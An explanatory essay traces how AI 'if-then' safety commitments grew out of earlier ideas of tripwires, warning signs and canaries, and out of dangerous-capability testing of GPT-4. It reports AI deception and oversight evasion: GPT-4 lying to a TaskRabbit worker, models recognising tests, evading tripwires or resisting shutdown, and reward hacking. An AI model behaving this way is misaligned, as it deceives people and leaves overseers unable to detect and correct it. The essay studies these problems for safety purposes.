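# From Tripwires and Warning Signs to If-Then Commitments: How Conditional AI Safety Promises Took Their Form

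## What is a conditional AI safety commitment?

A conditional AI safety commitment is a promise about what a company or government will do if an AI model becomes able to do something dangerous. Since 2023, at least a dozen AI companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, have published policies based largely on such promises, which are now usually called "if-then commitments". A 2024 primer from the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy research institute in Washington, gives the basic form: if a model has capability X, its developer must already have mitigations Y working, and must delay its own progress if necessary to have them ready in time.

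Engineers filling a new reservoir might make a similar agreement. While the valley is still dry, they decide that the water will not rise past a certain mark on the dam until workers have finished the spillway. If the spillway is late, they stop filling at the mark. They don't have to predict the rainfall or argue about safety while the water is rising. In the AI case, the water level corresponds to the model's capability, the spillway to the mitigations, and the halt in filling to the delay. The comparison is imperfect because nobody yet has a way to measure what an AI model can do that is as simple as reading a water gauge.

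In the primer's short example, if a model can walk a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, its developer must make sure that customers cannot easily get that help from it. If the developer cannot yet do so, it holds the model back.

Without that last step the promise would be only a statement of good intentions, but it is also the step that sets a company back against its competitors. In November 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, disclosed that the company had delayed the first and most expensive stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei called this "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Amodei described the delay as a precaution and said no security incident had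 prompted it, so it is a better example of what a company gives up by waiting than of a tripwire at work.

### The basic vocabulary

An AI model is a computer program that has learned from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its day. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis by more than 100 experts, uses "frontier AI" for systems that match or exceed today's most advanced ones, so a frontier model from 2023 no longer qualifies. Conditional commitments therefore mostly cover models that nobody has built yet.

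A model's weights are a very large set of numbers that store what it has learned and that training adjusts little by little. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model elsewhere and can also undo the training that makes it refuse harmful requests. This is why so many commitments include rules about preventing theft of the weights along with rules about how the model is used.

Deployment means putting a model into use, usually by giving customers access, but it can also include use by the developer's own staff. Under METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*, a proposal from September 2023, a developer that could not stop its model from helping with bioweapons would have to keep it from staff as well as customers. (METR, then called ARC Evals, is a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities.) Development means training and improving a model. It carries its own risks, since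 a thief can steal a model's weights before any customer has used the model.

A mitigation, which companies often call a "safeguard", is any measure that lowers the risk. Examples include training a model to refuse certain requests, screening what users ask and what the model answers, and tightly controlling which employees can access the model's weights.

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something that could cause severe harm, such as breaking into computer networks or guiding an amateur through making a pathogen. Some are little more than a biology exam. In others, volunteers work in a laboratory while researchers measure how much the model helps them.

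Writers use "threshold" for two different things. A capability threshold is a level of ability that a model either has or lacks. A risk threshold is a limit on harm, such as a maximum yearly probability of a mass-casualty attack. Aviation and nuclear power have explicit numerical risk thresholds. Bengio and colleagues observe in the 2026 safety report that companies' AI policies typically lack them and rely on capability thresholds instead.

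Capability is at best a proxy for risk. The danger of a model's advice on pathogens depends partly on factors outside the model, such as how strictly suppliers control synthetic DNA, and the Carnegie Endowment primer acknowledges that no AI risk is only about AI. The same capability could therefore be alarming in one year and tolerable in another. Commitments probably came to be based on capability because a developer can test its own model but has no comparable way to test the state of the world.

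### Why promise in advance?

One reason is that AI capabilities change quickly. Anthropic (2026), explaining the third version of its policy, described the policy as a way to handle risks that did not exist when the company wrote it but could emerge rapidly. When it published the first version, in September 2023, language models were essentially chat interfaces. By February 2026 they could browse the web, write and run code, and carry out long sequences of actions by themselves. Developers do not always foresee such changes. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023) noted in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* that new capabilities appear without anyone programming them and that people often discover them only after deployment.

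Mitigations, by contrast, can take a long time to build. Anthropic's first policy took effect on 19 September 2023, and its stricter mitigations against chemical and biological misuse followed twenty months later, in May 2025. Part of that time went to developing new software to detect and block dangerous content. The next steps look harder still. Anthropic cites a report by the research organization RAND, which judged that security strong enough to stop the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need government help. A developer that starts this kind of work only when a dangerous capability appears has started too late. One that has committed in advance can at least work backward from its own forecast of when the capability will arrive to estimate when to start hiring.

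Conditional commitments were taken seriously mainly for a political reason, which is that people who disagree, often bitterly, about whether catastrophic AI risks are close can still accept the same commitment. Someone who expects dangerous models next year thinks it will soon force serious mitigations, while someone who never expects them thinks it will only require the industry to run a few tests. METR designed its 2023 proposal to appeal to both camps. Bengio and colleagues made the same case for government policy, arguing that rules that take effect automatically at capability milestones will be strict if progress is fast and relaxed if it is slow, so legislators do not have to settle the forecast first.

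The conditional form narrows the dispute about timing but leaves the other disputes roughly where they were, so it produces less agreement than it might seem to. Both camps still have to trust the tests, and METR itself wrote that the argument holds if the evaluations are accurate enough. They also have to agree on where the threshold belongs and which mitigations would suffice, and a person's views on timing tend to influence both judgments. The Carnegie Endowment primer concedes that people who consider the danger huge and imminent will probably find no version of the framework cautious enough, since no test can fully rule out a capability. It also acknowledges a doubt from the other side, that nobody can usefully weigh the costs and benefits of an innovation ahead of time.

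Another objection is that the risks that matter most in five years may not be the ones people are writing thresholds for today, and a promise aimed at the wrong danger could waste effort or create false comfort. The usual reply is that many different dangers call for the same protections. Strong security around model weights helps whether a thief wants to use the model for bioweapons or hacking, and would plausibly help against threats nobody has thought of. This reply seems right for security, but it applies much less to mitigations tailored to a single kind of misuse. Some harms also do not suit conditional commitments at all. When damage builds up through many small incidents rather than a single catastrophe, responding to problems as they appear may work better than committing in advance.

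### Four questions to put to any version

Published commitments differ a good deal in substance even where their wording is similar. Readers can compare them by asking what the developer watches for, what methods it uses to detect it, what must happen once it is detected, and whom the promise binds.

Most company policies cover AI assistance with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, as well as advanced hacking and advanced autonomous behavior. A minority add other harms, such as large-scale unlawful discrimination. Even within one domain, policies can measure different things. According to the 2026 safety report, OpenAI's "High" level covers capabilities that could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, while xAI bases its thresholds on scores on public benchmarks, standardized tests that anyone can run. A benchmark score is easier for outsiders to check but is a less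 direct measure of the feared harm. Companies also need to justify their choice of thresholds. In a follow-up to its primer, the Carnegie Endowment (2024) could only hope that thresholds would eventually rest on extensive public analysis of which threats are credible and what the mitigations would cost.

An evaluation can sometimes show that a model has a dangerous capability, but it cannot reliably show that the model lacks one, because a model that fails today may succeed with better instructions, extra tools or a little more training. Bengio and colleagues concluded that any decision that depends on a model staying below a red line needs a large safety margin. The problem has since grown, as the 2026 safety report found that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, which means testing could miss a dangerous capability.

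The required response ranges from stopping development to getting a committee's approval. As Bengio and colleagues summarize the policies, Meta's calls for ending development at its "critical" level, while Amazon's keeps a model from public deployment until appropriate mitigations exist. NVIDIA's highest risk score leads to a detailed risk assessment and requires approval from an independent committee, and the company's own AI ethics committee would qualify. All three policies have the if-then form, but that form doesn't capture most of the differences between them.

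A conditional safety commitment has mostly bound only the company that made it, and only for as long as that company chooses. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research center GovAI, Anthropic was the first company to publish a policy making such commitments. Anthropic has issued nine versions of its policy, the latest of which took effect in July 2026. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal commentary posted on the day of the February 2026 rewrite, points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had expressly warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adhere to similar ones. Many readers had nonetheless taken the policy as something closer to an oath. Outside checks on whether companies keep their commitments remain limited, partly because no standardized external audit exists.

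Governments have begun to add their own obligations. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act push frontier developers to write and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. A duty to publish a framework is much weaker than a duty to stop at a given threshold.

### Timeline, 2012 to 2026

The phrase "if-then commitment" dates from 2023, and the detailed account of its parts from 2024. The idea behind it is older.

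- 2012–2016: Philosophers and machine-learning researchers write about "tripwires", checks that would expose or halt a misbehaving AI system.
- Early 2023: Researchers test frontier models for specific dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to copy themselves to new machines.
- September 2023: Anthropic publishes the first responsible scaling policy, and METR sets out what a good one should contain.
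- October 2023: Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023), in *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress*, call on major AI companies to make "if-then commitments".
- May 2024: Sixteen developers pledge at the AI Seoul Summit to publish frontier safety frameworks.
- Later in 2024: The Carnegie Endowment's primer takes the if-then commitment apart piece by piece, and its December follow-up asks where the tripwires should sit.
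- 2025: Several developers, Anthropic among them, apply stricter mitigations as a precaution because they cannot rule out that new models have crossed a threshold.
- February 2026: Anthropic rewrites its policy, separating what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry.
- November 2026: Anthropic announces the six-week training delay and, as Lotz reported, a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model in research on improving later ones.

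## What did "tripwire" and "warning sign" mean before 2023?

In writing about AI safety before 2023, "tripwire" usually meant a device that shut down a single AI system if it did something forbidden. "Warning signs" came up in a separate discussion about whether people would notice that powerful AI was close, and what they would do then. The later if-then commitment ties an observation to a response, as a tripwire does, but as with warning signs, the response depends on people, who have to make a decision and stand by it.

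### A switch attached to one machine

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), in *Thinking inside the box*, considered how to control an "Oracle AI", a hypothetical system that acts on the world only by answering questions. They saw no strong reason to think that AI would stop at human-level intelligence, and they worried that a far more intelligent system with flawed goals could steer the future toward those goals. Confining the system to answering questions would help, but it could still manipulate the people reading its answers. One extra precaution was a tripwire, which would automatically turn the system off if it crossed a boundary set by its operators.

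Nick Bostrom gave a fuller account two years later in *Superintelligence*, a book about machines that greatly surpass human intelligence. His tripwire runs diagnostic tests on an AI system, possibly without the system's knowledge, and shuts it down at signs of dangerous activity. The programmers can then study recordings of what happened and change the code before restarting, or abandon the project if the problem is serious enough.

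John Danaher's 2014 summary of the chapter for the IEET, a think tank on the ethics of new technology, divides tripwires into behavioral, ability and content types. Behavioral tripwires are placed around a confined AI to detect attempts to get out, for instance by radio. Bostrom also suggested bait, such as a fake network port wired to the off switch. If a system designed not to want internet access tried the port, its designers would know that their design had failed.

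Content tripwires monitor the system's internal processing for events such as a change in how it represents its final goals. The most ambitious version would detect when an AI first forms the intention to deceive its makers. Bostrom noted that such a monitor would have to run continuously, because the system might erase the evidence a moment later. He also doubted that it would work on every kind of AI, since some neural networks store information in ways that people cannot easily read.

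Ability tripwires come closest to today's commitments. The developers test the AI's skills at frequent intervals and step in if it is improving unexpectedly fast or approaching a dangerous level. In the IEET summary, they shut the system down. In Bostrom's own, milder version, they slow or pause it while they watch it more closely. Both versions call for action before the AI reaches a dangerous level, and companies now try to leave a safety buffer below their thresholds so that they can do the same. But Bostrom didn't name a particular test or level of skill, or say which protections would have to be in place before work could resume.

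In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) moved the tripwire from imagined superintelligence to ordinary machine learning. They thought extreme scenarios often led to needlessly speculative discussion, so they used the example of an office cleaning robot. If its designers reward the robot for seeing no mess, it may learn to close its eyes. The paper calls this "reward hacking", meaning a system earns a high score in a way its designers did not intend.

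The last of the paper's ten suggestions against reward hacking is to plant "trip wires". The designers deliberately leave a plausible loophole that the agent could exploit but wouldn't if its goals were right. They monitor the loophole and stop the agent as soon as it takes advantage. With the cleaning robot, the loophole might be an exposed setting that raises its cleanliness score without any cleaning. Amodei and his coauthors claimed only that the method might reduce the risk or at least help with diagnosis.

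Their trip wire, a planted loophole, tests whether an agent is inclined to misbehave, and it only works if the agent is already able to. A modern capability threshold concerns ability instead. A model crosses it once it could help someone build a biological weapon, even if it refuses every such request. Bostrom's three types covered both inclination and ability, so a reader who meets "tripwire" in an older text has to check which one the author meant.

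### Evasion, delay and impatience

Amodei and colleagues conceded that an agent capable of recognizing a tripwire could avoid the planted loophole while still taking less obvious harmful actions. Bostrom thought tripwires were important during a system's development, but he very much doubted that they could restrain a full superintelligence, which might find ways around anything humans had devised. If a system can evade a tripwire, it is hard to interpret one that isn't triggered, because the system may be safe or may have recognized the test. This worry was largely theoretical in 2014, but it is less so now that models often distinguish tests from real use.

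In *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, a 2026 conference paper, Conitzer also warns that if a plan consists of measuring an AI's general capability and switching it off when the result is alarming, the alarm could come too late. Almost any goal gives a system a reason to avoid being switched off, since it can't achieve much afterward. By the time people notice the danger, the system may already be able to prevent its own shutdown. Conitzer adds that people may not know what to look for, especially if the system is trying to avoid detection.

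His remedy is to make tripping the wire the AI's primary goal. Its designers give it the goal of being shut down and place an off switch behind a deliberately weak barrier, with a much stronger barrier around the whole arrangement. An AI with worrying abilities gets through the weak barrier and turns itself off. A less able one can't reach the switch, so it pursues its secondary goal of doing useful work. This would remove the motive for evasion, but the designers would have to build a weak barrier that an AI with any dangerous ability would get through, including abilities they hadn't thought of. They would also have to give the AI exactly the goal they intended. Conitzer acknowledges both difficulties.

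Some writers thought the problem was exaggerated. *Superintelligence 13*, a set of notes for a 2014 online reading group on Bostrom's book, quotes the technology writer Kevin Kelly, who saw a misbehaving AI as an engineering problem that people would fix by reprogramming it. It also quotes a reviewer, Brian Clegg, who wanted more attention to simple ways of pulling the plug, if necessary by shutting down the power station. These objections are reasonable for a system that sits in one building and shows its faults early. They are weaker if the system can hide its faults or copy itself elsewhere, which was what worried Bostrom.

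Bostrom's objection about people is the most relevant to the later commitments. A tripwire may work perfectly and still achieve nothing if impatient managers switch the system back on, or change it just enough to avoid triggering the tripwire next time. Conitzer raised the same concern twelve years later, imagining developers who keep strengthening the weak barrier so that their AI will stay on and finish its job. Bostrom advised designers to write down how they expected a system to behave and to set tripwires for any departure from those expectations, but he didn't propose that they promise publicly, in advance, how they would respond when one went off.

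Competition makes that kind of restraint harder. According to the reading-group notes, tripwires and similar controls may only stall a dangerous AI, leaving the careful project to be overtaken by a less careful one. The notes include the caveat that this may be too pessimistic, because a controlled AI might be useful enough to help its makers reach a more stable situation. In the discussion below them, a political scientist complained that commentators kept writing "we", as if every developer in the world belonged to one cooperative team. Years later, Anthropic's warning about its rivals reflected the same difficulty.

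### Would anyone recognize the signs?

A tripwire requires someone to be observing the machine. Most people are not doing so, and have to judge from the outside whether powerful AI is near. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the control of advanced AI, argued in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) that no sign would ever settle the question for them. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly the full range of intellectual tasks that people can.

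He began with a 1968 psychology experiment in which Bibb Latané and John Darley had students fill out a questionnaire in a room that slowly filled with smoke. In five of eight groups of three, nobody reacted to the smoke or reported it, even when it made them cough. Students who were alone responded 75 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for students seated beside two actors who pretended not to care. Each person was apparently checking whether the others were worried while trying to look calm.

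According to Yudkowsky, a fire alarm solves this social problem. It is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke coming from under a door, and he could not remember an alarm that had turned out to be real. But everyone hears it and knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for leaving. He expected AI to produce plenty of evidence for concern, but nothing that would work like a fire alarm.

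Yudkowsky based his case partly on historical examples. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, two years before they flew. Enrico Fermi was 90 percent confident in 1939 that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and three years later he oversaw the first one. Yudkowsky argued that if leading experts could be so wrong, outsiders who don't know the best current ideas will do worse, and that "decades away" feels the same to the forecaster whether the forecast is right or badly wrong. Both examples are of advances that came sooner than predicted, but he did not claim that this always happens.

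Yudkowsky also argued that people can always explain an achievement away. After a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, researchers mostly concluded that chess required less general intelligence than they had thought. The program AlphaGo impressed him more when it succeeded at the board game Go, because its methods looked more general, but he recognized that anyone could dismiss that success in the same way.

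Yudkowsky ran his own informal test of expert foresight at a conference where a panel of prominent AI researchers had mostly agreed that AGI was far off. He asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, he got two hesitant answers. One was that programs would not reach 80 or 90 percent on Winograd schemas, a test of language understanding on which they then scored 50 to 60 percent. A paper from around that time reported a score of about 70 percent, so the prediction had not failed, but the margin had shrunk quickly.

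Yudkowsky found another reason to distrust the forecasts in a 2017 survey of 352 researchers. Their combined estimate for an even chance of machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people was 44 years, but their estimate for automating every occupation was 121 years. Yudkowsky thought the respondents were producing numbers for something they could not estimate. A commenter on the essay suggested a less damning explanation. The people asked about occupations had first considered a series of increasingly difficult jobs, and may have wanted their last answer to be consistent with the earlier ones.

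MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* reproduced his argument that people could either act without an alarm or wait and, at best, act when it was too late to help much. His advice not to wait is strong for safety research, which can begin at any time, but harder to apply to costly measures such as withholding a product from customers. Few companies would take such a step unconditionally, years before they saw a danger, so somebody has to choose what would trigger it.

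Yudkowsky wrote that if astronomers saw aliens coming who would land in thirty years, anyone who wanted to do nothing yet should be able to produce a schedule of what to start and when. Someone without a schedule, he wrote, was procrastinating. One commenter on the essay pointed out that people respond to fire alarms partly because schools drill them to do so from childhood, and suggested that the AI field could perhaps pick a somewhat arbitrary advance and train people to act when it came. Another proposed asking researchers in advance what their personal fire alarm would be, so that they would find it harder to dismiss later.

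These replies contain much of the reasoning behind conditional commitments. Even when people disagree about what a warning sign proves, it can prompt action if they agreed beforehand how to respond to it. But the agreement does not make the sign more reliable, and they can still dispute whether the sign has appeared.

### Canaries

The computer scientist Oren Etzioni was more hopeful about finding useful signs. In 2020 he proposed watching for "canaries", named after the birds that miners carried underground to warn them of bad air. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *New article from Oren Etzioni* objected that canaries are reassuring only if there is ample time between their collapse and the arrival of AGI. Other experts expected less time than Etzioni did, so on their estimates the warning might come too late. The commenter referred readers to Yudkowsky's essay.

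In *Artificial Canaries* (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer and Jess Whittlestone addressed how to choose "canaries", or early warning signs. They acknowledged that others had used the term, but described their work as the first detailed attempt to say how people could identify and use canaries. The paper's acknowledgements thank the audience at an August 2020 workshop on evaluating AI progress for recognizing the work's potential.

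The method starts with an event people want to be warned about, such as language models undermining democracy or machines outperforming human workers at every task. It then proceeds in three steps.

1. Experts identify the key milestones on the way to the event.
2. They work out together which milestones depend on which others, and draw the result as a causal map with arrows from each milestone to those it helps bring about.
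3. They look for milestones that underpin many others, and these become the canaries.

In a hypothetical part of such a map, experts might think that a more flexible memory would help an AI to plan, learn from a few examples and hold a long conversation, while better speech recognition might help only with conversation. Memory would then be the canary, even if an advance in speech recognition drew more press coverage. The method relies on the idea that some capabilities make progress possible in many areas at once. As a real example, Cremer and Whittlestone cite techniques for training many-layered networks, which arguably prepared the way for unexpectedly rapid progress in recognizing images, translating text and transcribing speech.

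Cremer and Whittlestone saw their causal maps as an improvement on surveys that ask experts for dates. Such surveys show how much experts disagree but not why, or what would change their minds. Projects that track AI progress collect many indicators but have no systematic way to tell which matter most. A causal map at least shows where two experts disagree. However, it can provide warning only of routes that the experts thought to draw, and Cremer and Whittlestone called their method a prototype.

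A canary is also a much broader signal than a capability threshold. It marks progress toward something important, but the milestone itself may be harmless. Improved text summarization, for example, could be a canary. Canaries are therefore useful early, when there is still time to influence events, but they are poor triggers for a step as drastic as withholding a model.

Cremer and Whittlestone wanted early warnings to trigger public debate. They thought a small group of powerful people was largely shaping the effects of AI, and they hoped the warnings would give citizens the time and focus to intervene. The tools they had in mind included citizen juries and deliberative polls, in which members of the public study a question before giving their views. They distinguished these from consultations that merely lend legitimacy to a technology someone has already decided to build. Later company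 policies are much more specific about the response, but they leave the choice of thresholds mainly to the company.

### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

OpenAI had already made a conditional promise in April 2018, when it published its Charter. It was concerned that the last stage of AGI development would become a race that left no time for safety precautions. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI committed to stop competing with that project and start assisting it. It would work out the details in case-by-case agreements, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years."

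This promise dealt directly with competition and demanded more than a delay, since OpenAI would have to stop competing and help the rival that was ahead.

But the condition depended on another organization's prospects, so the clause required nothing of OpenAI while it was in the lead, however dangerous its own models had become. The clause also did not apply if the leading project was careless, since OpenAI had promised to help only a project that shared its values and took safety seriously. OpenAI could judge for itself whether a rival qualified, and the Charter named nobody who could overrule it. The Charter also did not explain what assistance would involve, so OpenAI could count either lending a few researchers or handing over all of its computers as help.

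The suggested trigger was a forecast, so Yudkowsky's objections apply to it. He thought that confident predictions about the timing of a breakthrough were rarely possible more than a year or two ahead, so the Charter's two-year window was at the limit of what he considered predictable. He also thought that only people with access to the leading project's results could see a breakthrough coming, but under the Charter, the company that had to recognize the moment was by definition outside that project.

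### Which of these ideas led to the later ones?

The table puts the same questions to each text that a reader might put to a modern commitment.

| Text | What to watch for | How to detect it | What happens then | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012 | An Oracle AI crossing a set boundary | Automatic checks around the system | The system shuts down | Nobody; a design proposal |
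| Bostrom, *Superintelligence*, 2014 | Suspicious behavior, growing ability or changes in internal processing | Detectors, bait, regular tests and internal monitoring | Shutdown, or a pause for closer study | Nobody; advice to designers |
| Amodei and colleagues, 2016 | An agent exploiting a planted loophole | Monitoring of the loophole | An alert, and the agent stops | Nobody; a research suggestion |
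| Yudkowsky, 2017 | No sign that everyone would accept | No dependable method | Start work without waiting | Nobody; an appeal to readers |
| OpenAI Charter, 2018 | A safety-conscious rival close to AGI | An estimate of its chances, by no stated method | OpenAI stops competing and assists | OpenAI, by its own word |
| Cremer and Whittlestone, 2021 | Milestones that underpin many others | Expert elicitation and causal maps | Public debate and closer monitoring | Nobody; a proposed method |

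The device sense of "tripwire" can be traced to Bostrom, who coauthored the 2012 paper and wrote the 2014 book. Readers of the book spread his definition through summaries and discussion groups. This sense was still in use in December 2024, when *Tripwire*, an AI Alignment Forum entry by plex and Dakara, defined the term as a mechanism that detects signs of misalignment in an advanced AI and shuts it down automatically. That same month, the Carnegie Endowment was using "tripwire" for a level of capability that should set off a developer's promised mitigations. The shared word is weak evidence that one use came from the other, since "tripwire" is an ordinary metaphor that a policy writer could use without having read Bostrom.

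The trip-wire passage in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* cites no source either, so its debt to Bostrom is plausible but undocumented. Two of the paper's authors were later close to the first responsible scaling policies: Dario Amodei went on to lead Anthropic, and Paul Christiano founded the research center where METR began. They had known about tripwires for years by then, but that doesn't show that the policies were built on them. Yudkowsky cited the paper in 2017, but only as an example of safety research that people could already do, not for its trip wires.

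The writing on canaries and the OpenAI Charter both resemble parts of the later if-then commitment, and people who worked on AI policy in 2023 could easily have read them, but that isn't enough to establish that either influenced it.

Holden Karnofsky, who wrote the Carnegie Endowment's primer, said in 2024 that there had been little discussion of such ideas before late 2023. That fits these six texts well if "such ideas" means full if-then commitments, since none of them contains one, but it is too sweeping if the phrase includes the separate parts. Nine years earlier, Bostrom had proposed regular ability tests linked to a pause and had warned that the pause would depend on the people in charge. OpenAI had publicly committed to making a sacrifice under a stated condition. In 2018, the field still lacked a developer willing to make a promise about the dangers of its own models, and it lacked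 tests specific enough to show when such a promise applied.

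## How did warning signs become tests of AI models?

Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it let an outside team from the Alignment Research Center (ARC) check whether the model could copy itself to new computers and earn the money to keep running there. The team, which later became METR, also tested Anthropic's model, Claude. Unlike Bostrom, who had meant his ability tests for a machine that did not exist, ARC could give a real model a task and see how far it got.

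### Could GPT-4 copy itself?

A language model on its own only produces text, so ARC connected GPT-4 to a simple program that ran the code the model wrote, let it reason step by step and let it hand work to copies of itself. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), ARC wanted to know whether this program, given a cloud server and a small amount of money, could make more money, set up further copies and become more robust. ARC tested it on parts of this task, such as installing a language model on a new server, hiding its traces on the current one and hiring people online for simple jobs.

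In *Crash Testing GPT-4*, an interview published that June, Beth Barnes explained how the team she led chose its tasks. They imagined the easiest way an AI could take over and picked out the hardest steps. When the model failed, they asked whether a slightly better tool would have let it succeed, supplied the tool and tried again. GPT-4 had no good way to browse the web, so a person carried out its browsing instructions by hand. Sometimes a person also chose the most promising of several actions the model proposed, or corrected a fact it had made up, to see whether a deeper problem remained.

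In one famous episode, GPT-4 needed to get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep out automated programs, so it messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs. The worker asked, half joking, whether it was a robot. The researchers had prompted the model to reason out loud, and it wrote that it should not reveal that it was a robot. It told the worker it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle. GPT-4 came up with the lie, but the researchers had set the task and a person was operating the web browser for it, so the episode is weak evidence of what the model would have managed alone.

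ARC gave all this help because it wanted an upper bound on what the model could do. Customers would soon have better tools than the testers did, and if a model fails a test only because it lacks a browser, the result is outdated as soon as somebody builds one for it. By the time of the interview, plug-ins had already added browsing.

GPT-4 was ineffective at replicating autonomously, even with help. In ARC's March 2023 update, Barnes reported that both models succeeded at several of the necessary components of the dangerous activities but could not plan and carry out the activities on their own. For instance, GPT-4 could list the steps of a phishing scam, but it took them in the wrong order and had not built the fake website its email was supposed to link to.

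This result didn't settle whether the released model was safe, because ARC had tested only earlier versions and couldn't fine-tune them (train them further on examples of a particular task). The final version could handle longer texts and was sometimes better at solving problems, and limits in both areas had held back the earlier versions. According to the technical report, a reliable judgment would require ARC to test the final model with its own fine-tuning. OpenAI released GPT-4 without waiting for those experiments, and it had published no policy that required it to wait.

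### A provisional line

The interviewer asked Barnes at what point she would tell a company that it could not release a model. She replied that the team was still working this out as it tried to draft standards. Its provisional threshold was whether a model could plausibly replicate autonomously if no human tried to stop it. She said developers should scale up models more capable than GPT-4 only after careful tests had shown that they fell below that threshold, or after disclosing some other argument for their safety. Even then, they should scale up in fairly small steps and test at each one.

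This was already close to a modern capability threshold, since it included an ability, a test for it and a step that should wait for the result. Barnes also wanted developers to pass the test both before building a much larger model and before releasing one, because use inside the company could be almost as risky as public use.

Self-replication was less obviously the right ability to watch. Barnes argued that most technologies do limited damage because a person has to decide when to use them, while a power-seeking agent that runs without human involvement has no such limit. But a model that could teach an amateur to make a pathogen might do enormous harm without ever copying itself, and ARC's threshold would not cover it. Barnes replied that the two dangers were linked, since an AI's easiest way to gain power might be to give confused people instructions for a bioweapon. That seems right,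 but it doesn't address a human terrorist using a less capable model, which is the case most later policies focus on.

The line was cautious because it assumed that nobody would resist the model. A model could cross it long before it could evade a determined effort to shut it down, which left a margin like what later policies call a safety buffer. Barnes also proposed giving auditors a fixed budget to improve a model with extra training and tools, then test the improved version. Developers would predict how much more capable such improvements might make the model over the following year, and those who predicted too little improvement might have to test more often.

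ARC Evals, as the team was then called, later published its method as a pilot study and named the ability "autonomous replication and adaptation". It became an independent organization, METR, in December 2023, and in September 2026 it was still testing models before their release, according to its list of updates. *ANCHOR* (2026), a paper on auditing AI agents, cites later research in which 11 of 32 systems could replicate themselves. That research used different tests, so the figure does not show how many systems would have met ARC's threshold.

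### From one test to a plan for using tests

ARC had tested one dangerous ability. In *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) asked how a developer would use a whole set of such tests. The paper, published in May 2023, had 21 authors, including staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. It focused on harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths, hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or comparable disruption to society and politics.

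The paper divides the tests into two kinds. For dangerous-capability evaluations, it lists nine abilities to look for, including hacking, deceiving people, acquiring weapons, building other AI systems and spreading to new computers. Alignment evaluations test whether a model is inclined to use such abilities harmfully, for example by pursuing goals nobody gave it or resisting shutdown.

Alignment looked harder to evaluate. A model might tell a tester that it doesn't mind being shut down, but this reveals little about what it would do if it had a real opportunity to prevent it. Shevlane and his coauthors therefore proposed, as a rule of thumb, that developers treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough for extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that its goals are bad. Under this rule, a developer has to worry about a capable model even if it has behaved perfectly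 so far. The rule could also misjudge a capable model that is trustworthy, so Shevlane and his coauthors allowed developers to deploy such a model given very strong evidence that it would behave as intended and very strong controls against misuse.

The paper then follows a model from planning to everyday use, with tests at each stage.

| Stage | What to test | What a worrying result could lead to |
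|---|---|---|
| Before training | Earlier and smaller models, to forecast what the planned one will be able to do | A delay, different training methods or a smaller model |
| During training | The unfinished model, at regular intervals | A pause while researchers look for the cause |
| Before release | The finished model, with help from outside researchers and auditors | No release, or a more restricted one |
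| After release | Updates to the model, and behavior that nobody anticipated | Changes to the deployment, or an end to it |

If tests showed that a model might have dangerous abilities, its developer would also need security against thieves, its own employees and the model itself. For instance, it could isolate the model from other systems and require two people to authorize any change to the infrastructure.

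The practical advice is that developers should avoid firm promises to customers or investors about a model's release date, and should have other useful work ready for their computers in case a training run stops. A company that has done neither will find it much harder to act on a bad result.

But the paper did not specify what score or level of ability would count as a bad result. It recommended delaying or pausing training when results were "sufficiently concerning", and it asked developers to write their own policies for "responding appropriately". This vagueness was probably unavoidable in May 2023, when early tests existed for only a few of the nine abilities and nobody had much experience interpreting them. Still, two companies could have followed the plan faithfully and responded to the same result in opposite ways.

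Shevlane presented the paper on Google DeepMind's website in *An early warning system for novel AI risks* (2023). He told Fortune, in *Top A.I. companies are getting serious about A.I. safety* (2023), that any safety standard for deployment would need tools for working out what a particular system can do and where it goes wrong. The paper also asked for some tests that people without technical training could understand, because these would help create "common knowledge" of the risks. Yudkowsky had said that a fire alarm creates this common knowledge and that AI would never have one. The resemblance may be a coincidence, but the connection to the earlier work on canaries is firmer, since Jess Whittlestone co-wrote both papers.

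Shevlane and his coauthors acknowledged that such a system could fail. GPT-3 had been in use for many months before researchers showed that prompting it to reason step by step made it much better at some tasks, so an early test would have underestimated it. Developers could also train a model to pass the tests, as Volkswagen had built cars to pass emissions checks. And people might trust the results too much. In 2025 *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* criticized developers for usually not explaining why their results, which often looked strong, indicated safety.

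### A role for governments

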